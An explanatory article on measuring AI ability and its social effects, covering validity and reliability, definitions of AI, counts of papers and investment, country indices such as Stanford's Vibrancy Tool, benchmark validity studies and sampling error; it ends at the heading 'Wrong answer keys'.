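# Measuring what AI can do and what it does to society

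## What measuring AI involves

Measuring artificial intelligence involves finding out what AI systems can do and how quickly that changes. It also involves finding out how the systems affect the people, companies and countries that use them. A company launching a new model will quote test scores, while a labour ministry wants to know about hiring. Nobody can directly measure how well a system reasons or whether it has made office workers worse off, so much of the work is deciding what to count instead and arguing about whether the count means what people think it means.

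### Models and agents

Most of the systems discussed here run on language models, programs that produce text (and often computer code or images) from patterns in very large collections of examples. Companies make them in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next piece of a text and adjusts the model's internal connections when the prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence that over 100 independent experts wrote for governments. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 puts the text alone at more than 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

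The second stage relies heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and the training process rewards good attempts so that similar ones become more likely. The reward may depend on which of two answers people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check that the answer is right. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, which can work through a long internal chain of thought before answering. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser and a memory, with extra software (scaffolding) that lets it plan and take many steps toward a goal with little supervision.

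It can be unclear exactly what a test of an AI model measures. The same model can do better when it has better tools or more computing power to spend on each answer, and it also changes during training. When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 5 for abilities relevant to biological weapons, it ran automated tests on several snapshots from different points in training, plus a version without the usual safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test. This method is sensible for finding the upper limit of a model's abilities, but not for predicting what an ordinary customer gets.

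### Constructs, proxies and two sorts of error

AI researchers have borrowed vocabulary from social scientists, who have long measured things they can't see. A construct is the abstract quality a researcher wants to measure, such as "reasoning" or "harm to workers", and a proxy is something observable that the researcher measures in its place. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of socioeconomic status, for which a researcher might use income as a proxy. Income works well enough for chief executives and baristas, but it places an artist with a small income near the bottom even if the artist has a large fortune.

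An indicator is a proxy that people track over time, or compare across places, to inform decisions. The yearly count of documented AI incidents is one. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compendium of AI statistics from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts it at 362, up from 233 in 2024. The construct there is presumably harm, and the count would also go up if people simply got better at reporting incidents. (Some researchers use the word more loosely. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply it to any variable that feeds into a measurement, for instance the number of times a system's output equates a social group with an animal, as one ingredient in a score for demeaning text.)

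Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach cite an example from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, in which a statistical model inferred teachers' effectiveness from their pupils' test scores. It gave a New York City teacher with over 26 years of experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A teacher's effectiveness does not change that much in a year, so the model's scores were unreliable.

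Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it claims to capture. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct it is named after. A measurement can be very repeatable and still have low validity. For example, some American health programmes offer extra help to the patients with the greatest needs, and many of these programmes identify those patients by predicting whose care will cost the most. Medical bills are reliable data, but costs also depend on access to care, and Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black.

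The difference between these failures is easiest to see in a little algebra. Suppose you measure a person's height several times with a ruler. Jacobs and Wallach write the $n$th measurement as

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

where $h$ is the true height and $\epsilon_n$ is a random error that averages out to zero. Take enough measurements and the average settles on $h$. Now suppose the heights come from dating websites, where people exaggerate (men more often than women, and by more). The measurement becomes $h + b + \epsilon_n$, with $b$ for the typical exaggeration, and the average settles on $h + b$. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper about using language models to grade other models, draws the line in the same place: random error is a problem of reliability, systematic error a problem of validity. Collecting more data shrinks the random part and leaves $b$ exactly where it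 was. This matters a good deal in AI, because running a model through another ten thousand questions is fairly cheap, and the result can be a very precise measurement of the wrong thing.

A proxy that starts out valid can also stop being valid. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once central banks used them for control. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the popular wording of Goodhart's law to Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Machine learning is unusually prone to this problem because training a model means pushing a number in the desired direction. People also push up published scores, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) gives three ways to do this on a public test without a matching gain in ability: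 train on data that contains the questions, publish results selectively, or tune the model to the tastes of the people who rate it.

### From computing power to effects on society

The things people measure about AI fall along a chain:

inputs to development → tested ability → performance in use → adoption → effects on society

Inputs are computing power, data, money and researchers. Tested ability is what a system does on a set task under controlled conditions. Performance in use is how well it does when people use it for real work. Adoption is how many people and organisations use it, and effects are the resulting changes in wages, schooling, crime and other areas.

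More computing power is some evidence that a model is better, and a higher score is some evidence that workers are getting more done. Developers spend heavily on computing power because it generally improves their models. But neither inference is certain, because each outcome also depends on causes that the earlier measurement doesn't capture.

The resources used to build a model are an imperfect guide to its ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Yet OpenAI probably used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 does better on a range of tests because training methods had improved. The mismatch is even larger in genomics, where Stanford HAI describes a model called GPN-Star that outperformed one nearly 200 times its size.

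The safety report uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between AI's tested ability and its performance in use. It cites a 2025 study in which experienced programmers believed that AI was making them more productive when it was slowing them down by 19% on complex tasks. The tools have changed a great deal since then, so the 19% is of historical interest, but the study remains a warning that users can misjudge whether AI is helping them. Another study cited in the report found that a model's accuracy alone does not reliably predict how well a person and the model do together. The gap is also widespread in medical research. Of more than 500 studies of clinical AI in a review that Stanford HAI describes, nearly half relied on exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data, so they give hospital managers little evidence of how well AI works with real patients.

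Adoption also doesn't closely track capability. On OSWorld, a test of whether agents can carry out tasks on an ordinary computer, success rates rose from 12% to about 66% by the spring of 2026, but the share of companies deploying agents was still in single digits in nearly every business function. The United States produces more of the top models than any other country but ranked 24th in the use of generative AI, at 28.3% of the population, compared with 61% in Singapore. Usage correlates strongly with national income, but income evidently can't explain the low US ranking.

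It is difficult to measure what adoption does to society. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), Raymond Perrault, a computer scientist who now co-chairs the AI Index, pointed out that people can ask their phones many more questions in a day than they could ever have looked up by hand, but it is unclear whether this makes them more productive. Counting users or questions doesn't show whether it does.

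These gaps compound, so the inputs can predict the effects very poorly even when each link is a reasonable proxy for the next. Suppose, for illustration, that each link correlates with the next at 0.7, which most social scientists would be happy with, and that each link influences only the one after it. Then the correlation between the first link and the last is $0.7^4 \approx 0.24$, and the inputs account for about 6% of the variation in the effects. The true figures are unknown.

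Evidence about the link itself would help, such as a trial that gives AI to some workers and not others, or a check of whether users do better with the models that score higher. The second example tests what Jacobs and Wallach call predictive validity, which is whether a measurement predicts something outside itself. Such evidence is often missing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites research by Meimandi and colleagues, who found that tests of AI agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims based on them.

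There is a decent argument for using early measurements such as test scores, because effects on society take years to show up in statistics. A government that waits for those statistics may act too late, while one that acts on test scores may bring in rules that have no effect or do harm. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma". It explains why so much policy relies on measurements known to be indirect.

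### The Stanford workshop and its six problems

Governments measured AI long before anyone treated the whole chain as a single subject, but they tended to measure one ability at a time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives examples from the United States. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produced a dataset of handwritten digits that became a standard benchmark for image recognition, and the military research agency DARPA ran contests for self-driving cars and robots.

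On October 30, 2019, the AI Index brought over 150 experts to Stanford, from computer science, economics, law, human rights and elsewhere, to discuss the measurement of AI as one problem. Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*, wrote up the more than 40 presentations and drew six problems out of them:

1. Defining AI. Without an agreed boundary, figures for research, investment and jobs cover different things.
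2. Deciding what counts as progress. Researchers mostly compared accuracy on public datasets. Working on a single dataset can overstate progress, and when researchers drop easy datasets for harder ones, they break the long-run record.
3. Using bibliometrics, the counting of papers, citations and authors, to see who contributes to AI and how research reaches practical use.
4. Measuring economic impact, especially on jobs. Skills, software and data are hard to put a value on, and harder still in developing countries.
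5. Measuring societal impact, which took in sustainable development, diversity, human rights and security. Others had already proposed 169 metrics for human rights and the United Nations' development goals, but there was little organised data on where anyone was using AI for such purposes.
6. Measuring the risks of deployed systems, such as fake videos, surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The workshop took place three years before ChatGPT came out, but its list is still more relevant than one might expect. Several speakers were already worried about the gaps between test results, adoption and long-term effects. Christopher Potts of Stanford pointed out that claims of "human-level performance" were always based on scores from narrow benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). Mohsen Bayati noted that many methods in medical informatics had promising published results but few users.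 The economist Susan Athey, who gave the opening talk, wanted short-term measures that predict long-term outcomes, because it is impractical to wait ten years to find out whether a programme raised people's earnings. Erik Brynjolfsson, another economist, stressed that organisations take a long time to reorganise around a new technology before productivity rises.

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, compared AI measurement to a car industry without horsepower, in which one company advertises 100,000 "foxpower" and its rival 700,000 "flypower". A common unit would help people compare such claims, but it would do less about a problem Perrault raised in the same interview. People who want more government funding for AI have an incentive to present numbers showing that there is too little funding, and others have an incentive to present different numbers showing that there is plenty.

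### Who produces the numbers

AI companies have the largest stake in the results and the best access to the systems. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Claude Opus 5 in-house, with some outside testers. Companies also use scores to sell their models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for the model, leads with results such as 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

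FrontierMath comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks computing power, data and test results across the AI industry. OpenAI paid for work on developing the benchmark and was for a time the only AI company with access to it. Epoch AI has conceded that this lowered confidence in the results for OpenAI's models, and that it made a mistake in how it disclosed the funding. Most of its money comes from donations, including a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. But Epoch AI is open about having some stake in the industry. Its *Funders* page also lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and the organisation keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

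METR, another nonprofit, studies what AI agents can do by themselves and whether their developers could lose control of them. It takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models.

The AI Index mostly compiles figures from other sources, including the consultancy McKinsey, LinkedIn, GitHub and Epoch AI. Its steering committee includes Clark, who now works at Anthropic, and James Manyika of Google. The introduction to the 2026 edition warns that much of the data in the field comes from organizations with a stake in the technology's success.

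Public bodies also measure AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gathers economic and policy data, and it worked with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* team on four scenarios for AI ability in 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute test models directly. None of these bodies sells a model, but the governments behind them often want their own AI industries to grow. Public bodies also rely on nonprofits. The AI Security Institute donates to METR, and the European Union's AI Office has hired both METR and Epoch AI for technical advice.

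## Deciding what counts as AI, and counting papers, money and countries

Anyone counting AI papers, companies or systems first has to decide which ones count as AI, and different answers can give very different totals. Mishra and colleagues report that participants in the 2019 Stanford workshop struggled to agree on who is an AI practitioner and what an AI company is. Susan Woodward of Sandhill Econometrics asked whether AI companies were the ones that produced AI tools, the ones that used them, or both. The choice matters more now. Stanford HAI counts 1,953 newly funded AI companies in the United States in 2025, but it also puts AI adoption among organisations at 88%, so most companies would be AI companies if the definition included those that use AI.

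### Definitions by function and by likeness to people

Some definitions of AI describe a technical function, such as making predictions or choosing actions that achieve a set goal. Others depend on whether the system thinks or behaves as a human would. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) examines who prefers each kind of definition.

The team first invited AI researchers to write their own definitions. Only 18 did, and 72% of their definitions emphasised function. The sample is tiny, and the two people who sorted the answers initially agreed on just 56% of them. A second survey is better evidence. It gave 86 researchers four definitions to choose from, and 65% preferred one based on function. The team then read 40 policy documents from governments, companies and other organisations, and found that 57% of the definitions in them compared AI with human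 thought or behaviour. Fifteen documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

The two approaches classify some ordinary software differently. An automated licence plate reader finds and reads number plates in camera images, which doesn't make it seem much like a person. Earlier research had found that city employees did not think of these readers as AI, but 80% of the researchers in the first survey agreed that they were. In the same survey, 93% agreed that Apple's assistant Siri was AI, 60% that the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner was, and 11% that an infrared camera was. If a city passed a law requiring a list of all its AI systems, one based on the employees' definition would omit the plate readers.

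Krafft and colleagues worried that defining AI by comparing it with people would draw attention to hypothetical future machines and away from systems already in use. Language models have weakened that argument, because a chatbot fits both kinds of definition and hundreds of millions of people use one. The argument still applies to license plate readers and other software that makes consequential decisions without conversing.

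They recommended the OECD's 2019 wording as a good definition for policy. It covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". In 2023 the OECD revised the definition to describe an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", including content such as text and images. The objectives can be explicit or implicit, so the definition covers a model that acquired its goals during training without a programmer specifying them.

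The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines AI in nearly the same words. A system must have some degree of autonomy. It may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so a model that learns nothing after release still qualifies. The main test in both definitions is whether the system "infers." The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules people have written, such as a basic payroll program, but includes systems that reason from encoded knowledge. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude some very simple statistical methods, such as forecasting a shop's daily sales from its past average.

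Neither definition requires the system to be impressive. This makes it easier to compare one year with another, because people's idea of AI keeps changing. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". The disadvantage is that a spam filter and the most capable model in the world each count as one AI system. Legislators who want to single out the most powerful models therefore add another test, such as the computing power used in training.

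### Counting papers and patents

To count AI research, an analyst starts with a large database of publications and picks out the ones about AI. The simplest method is a keyword search, which takes little effort and is easy for others to repeat. But a search for "neural network" also returns papers about brains, "transformer" also returns papers about electrical engineering, and a list of terms from 2015 misses techniques named later.

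Krafft and colleagues checked their results by searching the policy definitions for the word "human". The search put the share that compared AI with people at 62%, while their reading had put it at 57%. Such a search can mislead. It would count the OECD's 2019 definition as a comparison with people because it contains the phrase "human-defined objectives", even though the definition describes a function.

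Another method uses the subject codes that publishers and databases attach to papers. The people or systems that assign these codes have more information than a single keyword, but the codes follow the boundaries of academic fields, so a paper on using AI to read chest scans may be coded as radiology. At the Stanford workshop, Maria de Kleijn-Lloyd warned against filtering out work that is closely related to AI but falls outside the chosen definition.

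A trained classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples and then classifies new papers. CSET, which supplies the publication figures for Stanford's country rankings, has used this approach. A classifier can recognise an AI paper that contains none of the expected keywords. However, it reproduces whatever definition of AI the people who labelled the examples had in mind, and its errors can be hard to see in the total. Suppose a database holds 1,000 AI papers, and a classifier finds 850 of them and wrongly adds 150 others. The total would still be 1,000. But if the missed papers were mostly in Chinese and the wrongly added ones mostly in English, the comparison between countries would be wrong even though the total was right.

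The 2023 edition of the AI Index gave about 200,000 AI publications for 2010, while the 2024 edition gave about 88,000 for the same year, even though both took their data from CSET. Their growth figures are much closer. The older series rises about 2.5 times by 2021, and the newer one about 2.7 times by 2022. So the trend looks fairly trustworthy, but anyone quoting the worldwide total of AI papers should say which count it comes from.

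The analyst then has to assign each paper to a country, usually by the authors' institutions. When a paper has authors in several countries, full counting credits each country with a whole paper, while fractional counting divides one paper's credit among them. If country A publishes 100 papers, each written half-and-half with a foreign partner, and country B publishes 80 by itself, full counting puts A ahead by 100 to 80, but fractional counting puts B ahead by 80 to 50. Counting by institution raises the same problem, and one researcher may also list both a university and a company.

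Even with a settled method, the analyst must decide whether to count papers or measure their influence. Stanford HAI reports that China leads the world in both AI publications and citations to them. The Chinese state institute behind a rival country index reports that China still trails the United States in highly cited papers at the top AI conferences. Both can be true because a country can collect the most citations overall by publishing many moderately cited papers.

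Analysts who count AI patents must also decide what counts as AI. A company can file for a patent on one invention in several countries, so analysts who want to count inventions must group the filings into families. They also have to choose whether to count applications or granted patents, and whether to assign each one to the country of the inventor, the owner or the patent office. Which country leads depends largely on the statistic. In Stanford HAI's figures, China leads in patents granted, the United States in high-impact patents and South Korea in patents per person.

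### Counting money

It is hard to decide which money counts as AI investment, even though money, unlike research, comes in a common unit. Raymond Perrault gives the example of a self-driving car, in which AI is a small share of the cost, but without it the vehicle would be an ordinary car. If a company raises $1 billion to build such cars and spends a tenth of it on AI, an analyst could reasonably record either $1 billion or $100 million of AI investment. Two databases that make different choices will differ by a factor of ten on that deal.

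Most published totals for AI investment start from deals. The data firm Quid, which supplies the AI Index, sorts them into private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, to $581.7 billion, with the money concentrated in a few countries, companies and deals. That figure includes mergers, acquisitions and minority stakes, and private investment alone came to $344.7 billion (Digital Applied's guide to the index, 2026).

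An acquisition mostly moves an existing company from one owner to another. The price reflects what the buyer thinks AI is worth, but the money may not fund any new researchers or chips. Counts of deals also leave out what large technology companies spend on AI from their own budgets. At the Stanford workshop, Dan Rock of MIT argued that AI costs a lot to develop and little to copy, so the amount invested may be a poor guide to the value of the result.

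American companies received $285.9 billion of the private investment, or about 83%, and Chinese companies $12.4 billion. The comparison probably understates China's spending, as Stanford HAI acknowledges, because the Chinese state invests through government guidance funds. Quartz gives an estimate of $184 billion from these funds to Chinese AI firms since 2000. Spread evenly over the period, that would be about $7 billion a year, which would add more than half to China's 2025 figure and still leave it below a tenth of the American one. (The spending was surely not even, so this is only a rough check.)

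Public spending is harder to find because budgets rarely have a line for AI. At the workshop, Michael Page presented an estimate of US government investment based on transactions, solicitations and budgets. Stanford HAI now estimates in its AI Index that US public investment came to about $20.4 billion in contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, compared with roughly $3.7 billion in contracts in Europe. Contracts and grants don't include the salaries of government staff who work on AI.

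### How country rankings work

Governments and newspapers like to know which country is "ahead in AI", and a composite index ranks countries by combining many indicators into one score. Building one involves selecting the indicators, normalising them (putting them on a common scale), giving each a weight, and adding them up. The weights can change the ranking even when everyone agrees on the data. Suppose country A scores 0.9 on research and 0.4 on adoption, and country B scores 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, A leads by 0.65 to 0.60, but if adoption counts for 70% of the score, B leads by 0.64 to 0.55.

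| Weight on research | Weight on adoption | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

A leads with equal weights, but B leads when adoption counts for enough that research's weight falls below 3/7, or about 0.43. The data can't settle whether research deserves more weight than that, because the answer depends on what the reader means by being ahead.

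Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is probably the best-known index of this kind. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) defines vibrancy as the level of AI activity, development and impact in a country. The version it describes covered 36 countries with 42 indicators in eight groups: research, infrastructure, the economy, education, government policy, public opinion, responsible AI and the gender balance among AI workers. The indicators included patents, private investment, internet speed and the tone of social media posts about AI.

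The tool normalises each indicator with the formula

$$x = 100 \times \frac{\text{country's value} - \text{lowest value}}{\text{highest value} - \text{lowest value}}$$

The formula gives the top country 100 and the bottom one 0, so a large lead by one country pushes the other scores towards zero. If the lowest value is near zero, the 2025 private investment figures would give the United States 100 and China about 4. A method based on rank order would put China near the top. Scores are also relative, so a country can double its investment and still lose points if the leader triples its own.

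Four senior members of the AI Index team chose the default weights. Each weighted the pillars and indicators by how relevant they seemed, and the tool uses the median. The team considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave them lower weights because the data covered too few countries. That is a defensible way to handle poor data, but a low weight can therefore reflect either a judgement about importance or a lack of data. Users can set their own weights with sliders.

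Poor data also affected the contents of the index. Fattorini and colleagues wanted to include the percentage of businesses using AI, but the surveys covered too few countries, so their index of AI activity and impact had no direct measure of business use. The education pillar counted only AI degree programmes taught in English, which presumably helps Britain more than Japan. When a country had no figure for an indicator, the tool filled in the median of the other countries, so one that published no data would look average.

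In Stanford's ranking for 2023, the United States scored 70.06, China 40.17 and the United Kingdom 27.21. India came fourth, as Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024) reported. Stanford released a new version a year later. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes its extended data and "streamlined indicator set", and Eastern Eye's *India ranks third in Stanford's Global AI rankings* mentions seven pillars instead of eight.

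The new version also revised the rankings for earlier years. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* shows India rising from seventh place in 2023 to third in 2024, and the United Kingdom from sixth to fifth. But the earlier release had ranked India fourth and the United Kingdom third for 2023, so going by the rankings as Stanford first published them, India moved up one place and the United Kingdom fell two. The revised series is the better guide to change because it treats both years the same way, but most people who remember a ranking remember the one reported in the news.

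Indices can also rank countries in the same order but show different gaps between them. Stanford's index and one published by the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China with Peking University both put the United States first and China second. Stanford's scores for 2024 were 78.60 for the United States and 36.95 for China, a gap of almost 42 points. The Chinese index, which uses 41 indicators for 46 countries, shows a gap of 19.96 points for 2024 and 17.95 for 2025, according to 刘 (2026) in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, a news story in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Whether China appears close behind depends on the choice of indicators, scales and weights, and a point on one index is not equivalent to a point on the other.

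### The Global Index on Responsible AI

Other indices rank countries on how they govern AI. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind the second edition of an index that scores 135 countries on 38 indicators. More than 160 researchers, reviewers and coordinators looked for public evidence of laws, policies, government programmes and civil society activity on subjects such as children's rights, labour protections and safety. Government policy makes up 60% of the score, civil society engagement 10%, and background conditions such as the rule of law 30%. A country then loses between 4% and 10% of its score if there is credible evidence that its government has used AI in unacceptable ways, such as social scoring.

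The index gives a country up to 22 points for each policy subject. Up to 12 of these depend on the type of document, with 7 for a guideline and 1 for a draft. Having an implementing body, a plan, a budget and monitoring arrangements adds at most 1 point in total. Government programmes earn 2 points each, up to 6. A binding law can therefore score well with few arrangements for implementing it, although the second edition gives implementation more attention than the first did.

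Adeleke and colleagues are unusually open about how much the ranking depends on their choices. They recalculated it with other scales and weights and published a range of ranks for each country. Norway came first every time. China ranks 42nd, with a range from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa ranks 77th, with a range from 48th to 79th. Recalculation can't fix missing evidence. The penalty for unacceptable uses depends on journalists or campaigners documenting them, which is hardest where governments restrict information most.

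Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) report in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* that the average country scores about 35 out of 100. They found evidence of implementation in 55% of the cases where a country had an active policy framework. The index doesn't assess individual AI systems or companies, and they state that it doesn't measure the effectiveness of policies or the real-world impacts of AI. For example, a government retraining programme earns its two points whether or not the people who complete it find work.

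## How a benchmark turns tasks into a score

Researchers rely mostly on benchmarks to measure how well AI systems work, which publication counts and country rankings don't show. Anyone who builds and uses a benchmark has to decide what ability to measure, what kind of task to set, which questions to include, how to put them to the model, how to mark the answers, and what to conclude from the total. A mistake in any of these decisions affects the score, but is usually impossible to see from the score itself.

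### GSM8K, step by step

OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, in 2021. It is now mostly of historical interest. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) reported in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that the leading models of the time scored about 95%, and some developers had already stopped publishing their GSM8K scores. But the benchmark is easy to follow, and several research teams have since examined it closely.

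*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the ability GSM8K tests as "multi-step mathematical reasoning". The task is to answer short word problems, such as working out what Peter pays for 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50 each. GSM8K's creators gave the problem writers diverse starting prompts to get a varied sample, and other people tested the problems before release.

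A tester then sends each problem to the model, perhaps with worked examples or an instruction to think step by step. A program takes the last number in the reply and compares it with the stored answer, which is 7 for the problem about Peter's shopping. This is called exact-match scoring, and the benchmark score is the percentage of answers that match. Finally, the tester draws a conclusion from the score, which might be that a model with 95% is good at grade-school mathematics or, more ambitiously, that it can reason.

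The ambitious claim needs much more support. A model can get Peter's bill wrong because it misread the question, planned the calculation badly or made an arithmetic mistake, and the score is the same in each case. GSM8K's creators knew this and gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics but want more clarity when people treat the result as evidence of logical reasoning.

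### Kinds of validity evidence

No single number is enough to show whether a benchmark has construct validity. Psychologists, who have worked on the problem since the 1950s, collect several kinds of evidence. This table illustrates them with checks on GSM8K.

| Kind of validity | What it requires | A possible check on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The tasks cover all the important parts of the ability | Compare the problems with a school syllabus |
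| Predictive | Scores predict later performance on something else | See whether higher-scoring models make better tutors |
| Ecological | The tasks and conditions resemble real use | Compare the problems with the sums people bring to chatbots |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other tests of the same ability | Compare model rankings on another set of word problems |
| Discriminant | Scores agree less with tests of other abilities | Compare model rankings on a test of historical facts |

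A benchmark can do well on one of these and badly on another. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable for people, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can handle large numbers. Scores on another competition with the same rule might closely match AIME scores, which would look like good convergent evidence, but both tests would have the same gap.

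### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark designers provide such evidence. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and an AI model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

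Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, can mean many things. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-language request into a working database query. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

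The last figure is the hardest to excuse, because a basic error bar takes one line of arithmetic, whereas people may never agree on a definition of reasoning.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time. It's safer to read 47.8% as "roughly half", especially since deciding whether a definition is contested takes judgement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference.

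### Comparing 56 benchmarks with each other

A benchmark can be well justified in its paper and still not work, so it helps to look at the scores too. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 covering capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 covering safety properties such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. They labelled each benchmark with the concept its creators said it measured, ranked the models on each one, and calculated how well every pair of rankings agreed. If the benchmarks measure what their creators say, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models in a similar order, and a reasoning benchmark should agree less with a knowledge benchmark. The team dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, which left 48.

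The capability benchmarks converged but mostly failed to discriminate. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other, but often agreed just as well with knowledge benchmarks. Many of the safety benchmarks didn't converge. Two bias benchmarks, or two refusal benchmarks, could rank models in unrelated or even opposite orders. The safety benchmarks did show one intended contrast. Models that did well on refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which penalise models for refusing harmless ones.

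The study also found that BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, may be mislabeled. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there is no way to tell. A model that picks John may have absorbed a stereotype, or it may just be bad at noticing missing information. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, so a company could report progress on bias when its model has mainly got better at reasoning.

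Desai and colleagues show that separate scores for reasoning and knowledge often add less information than you would expect from their labels. A model built with more data and computing power tends to improve at most tasks at once, so scores for different abilities can rise together, just as people with long arms usually have long legs. The study did not separate this general ability from the specific ones, so it can't settle whether reasoning and knowledge are distinct in language models.

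Weak agreement among safety benchmarks also has more than one explanation. "Bias" may cover several unrelated problems, so two good tests of it could disagree. The labels were broad, and the team assigned many of them itself because benchmark papers were vague. The study excluded tasks with more than one exchange, so it provides no evidence about benchmarks for agents.

### Sampling error

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions its designers could have asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. If a model gets a proportion $p$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

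$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 500} \approx 0.018$, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, which gives 80% plus or minus 3.5 points.

Suppose a rival model scores 83% on its own sample of 500 questions. Both scores contain error, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points. The 95% interval for the rival's lead runs from −1.8 to 7.8 points, which includes zero, so the scores don't show which model is better. More questions would reduce the error, but halving it takes four times as many. Narrowing the interval for an 80% score to plus or minus 1 point takes about 6,100 questions.

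Gaps of this size are common in practice. Stanford HAI reports that on some tests of tax, finance and legal work, as little as 3 points separates the top 15 models. Epoch AI compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with its own results. For Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported 74.9% and Epoch AI measured 73.2%. The standard error was 3.2 points, so chance could easily explain the 1.7-point gap.

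Two models usually answer the same questions, however, and then the calculation for separate samples throws away useful information. Some questions are hard for everyone. If both models get a question right, or both get it wrong, it is no evidence about which is better, so only the disagreements matter. Let $w$ be the number of questions that only the second model gets right, and $l$ the number that only the first gets right. The second model's lead is $(w-l)/n$, with standard error

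$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{w + l - \frac{(w-l)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose again that the first model gets 400 of the 500 questions right and the second gets 415. Those totals can arise in many ways, two of which are shown below.

| Only the second model right | Only the first model right | Lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 3 points | 1.1 to 4.9 |
| 65 | 50 | 3 points | −1.2 to 7.2 |

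The second model is very probably better if it has 20 wins and 5 losses, but it may just have been lucky if it has 65 wins and 50 losses. The published averages are 80% and 83% in both cases, so a reader needs the results for each question to know which case applies.

Even a correct interval covers only chance variation in which questions were selected, not systematic errors such as wrong answers in the answer key. It also relies on the questions being a random sample of the relevant tasks, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used random sampling even in part.

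### Wrong answer keys

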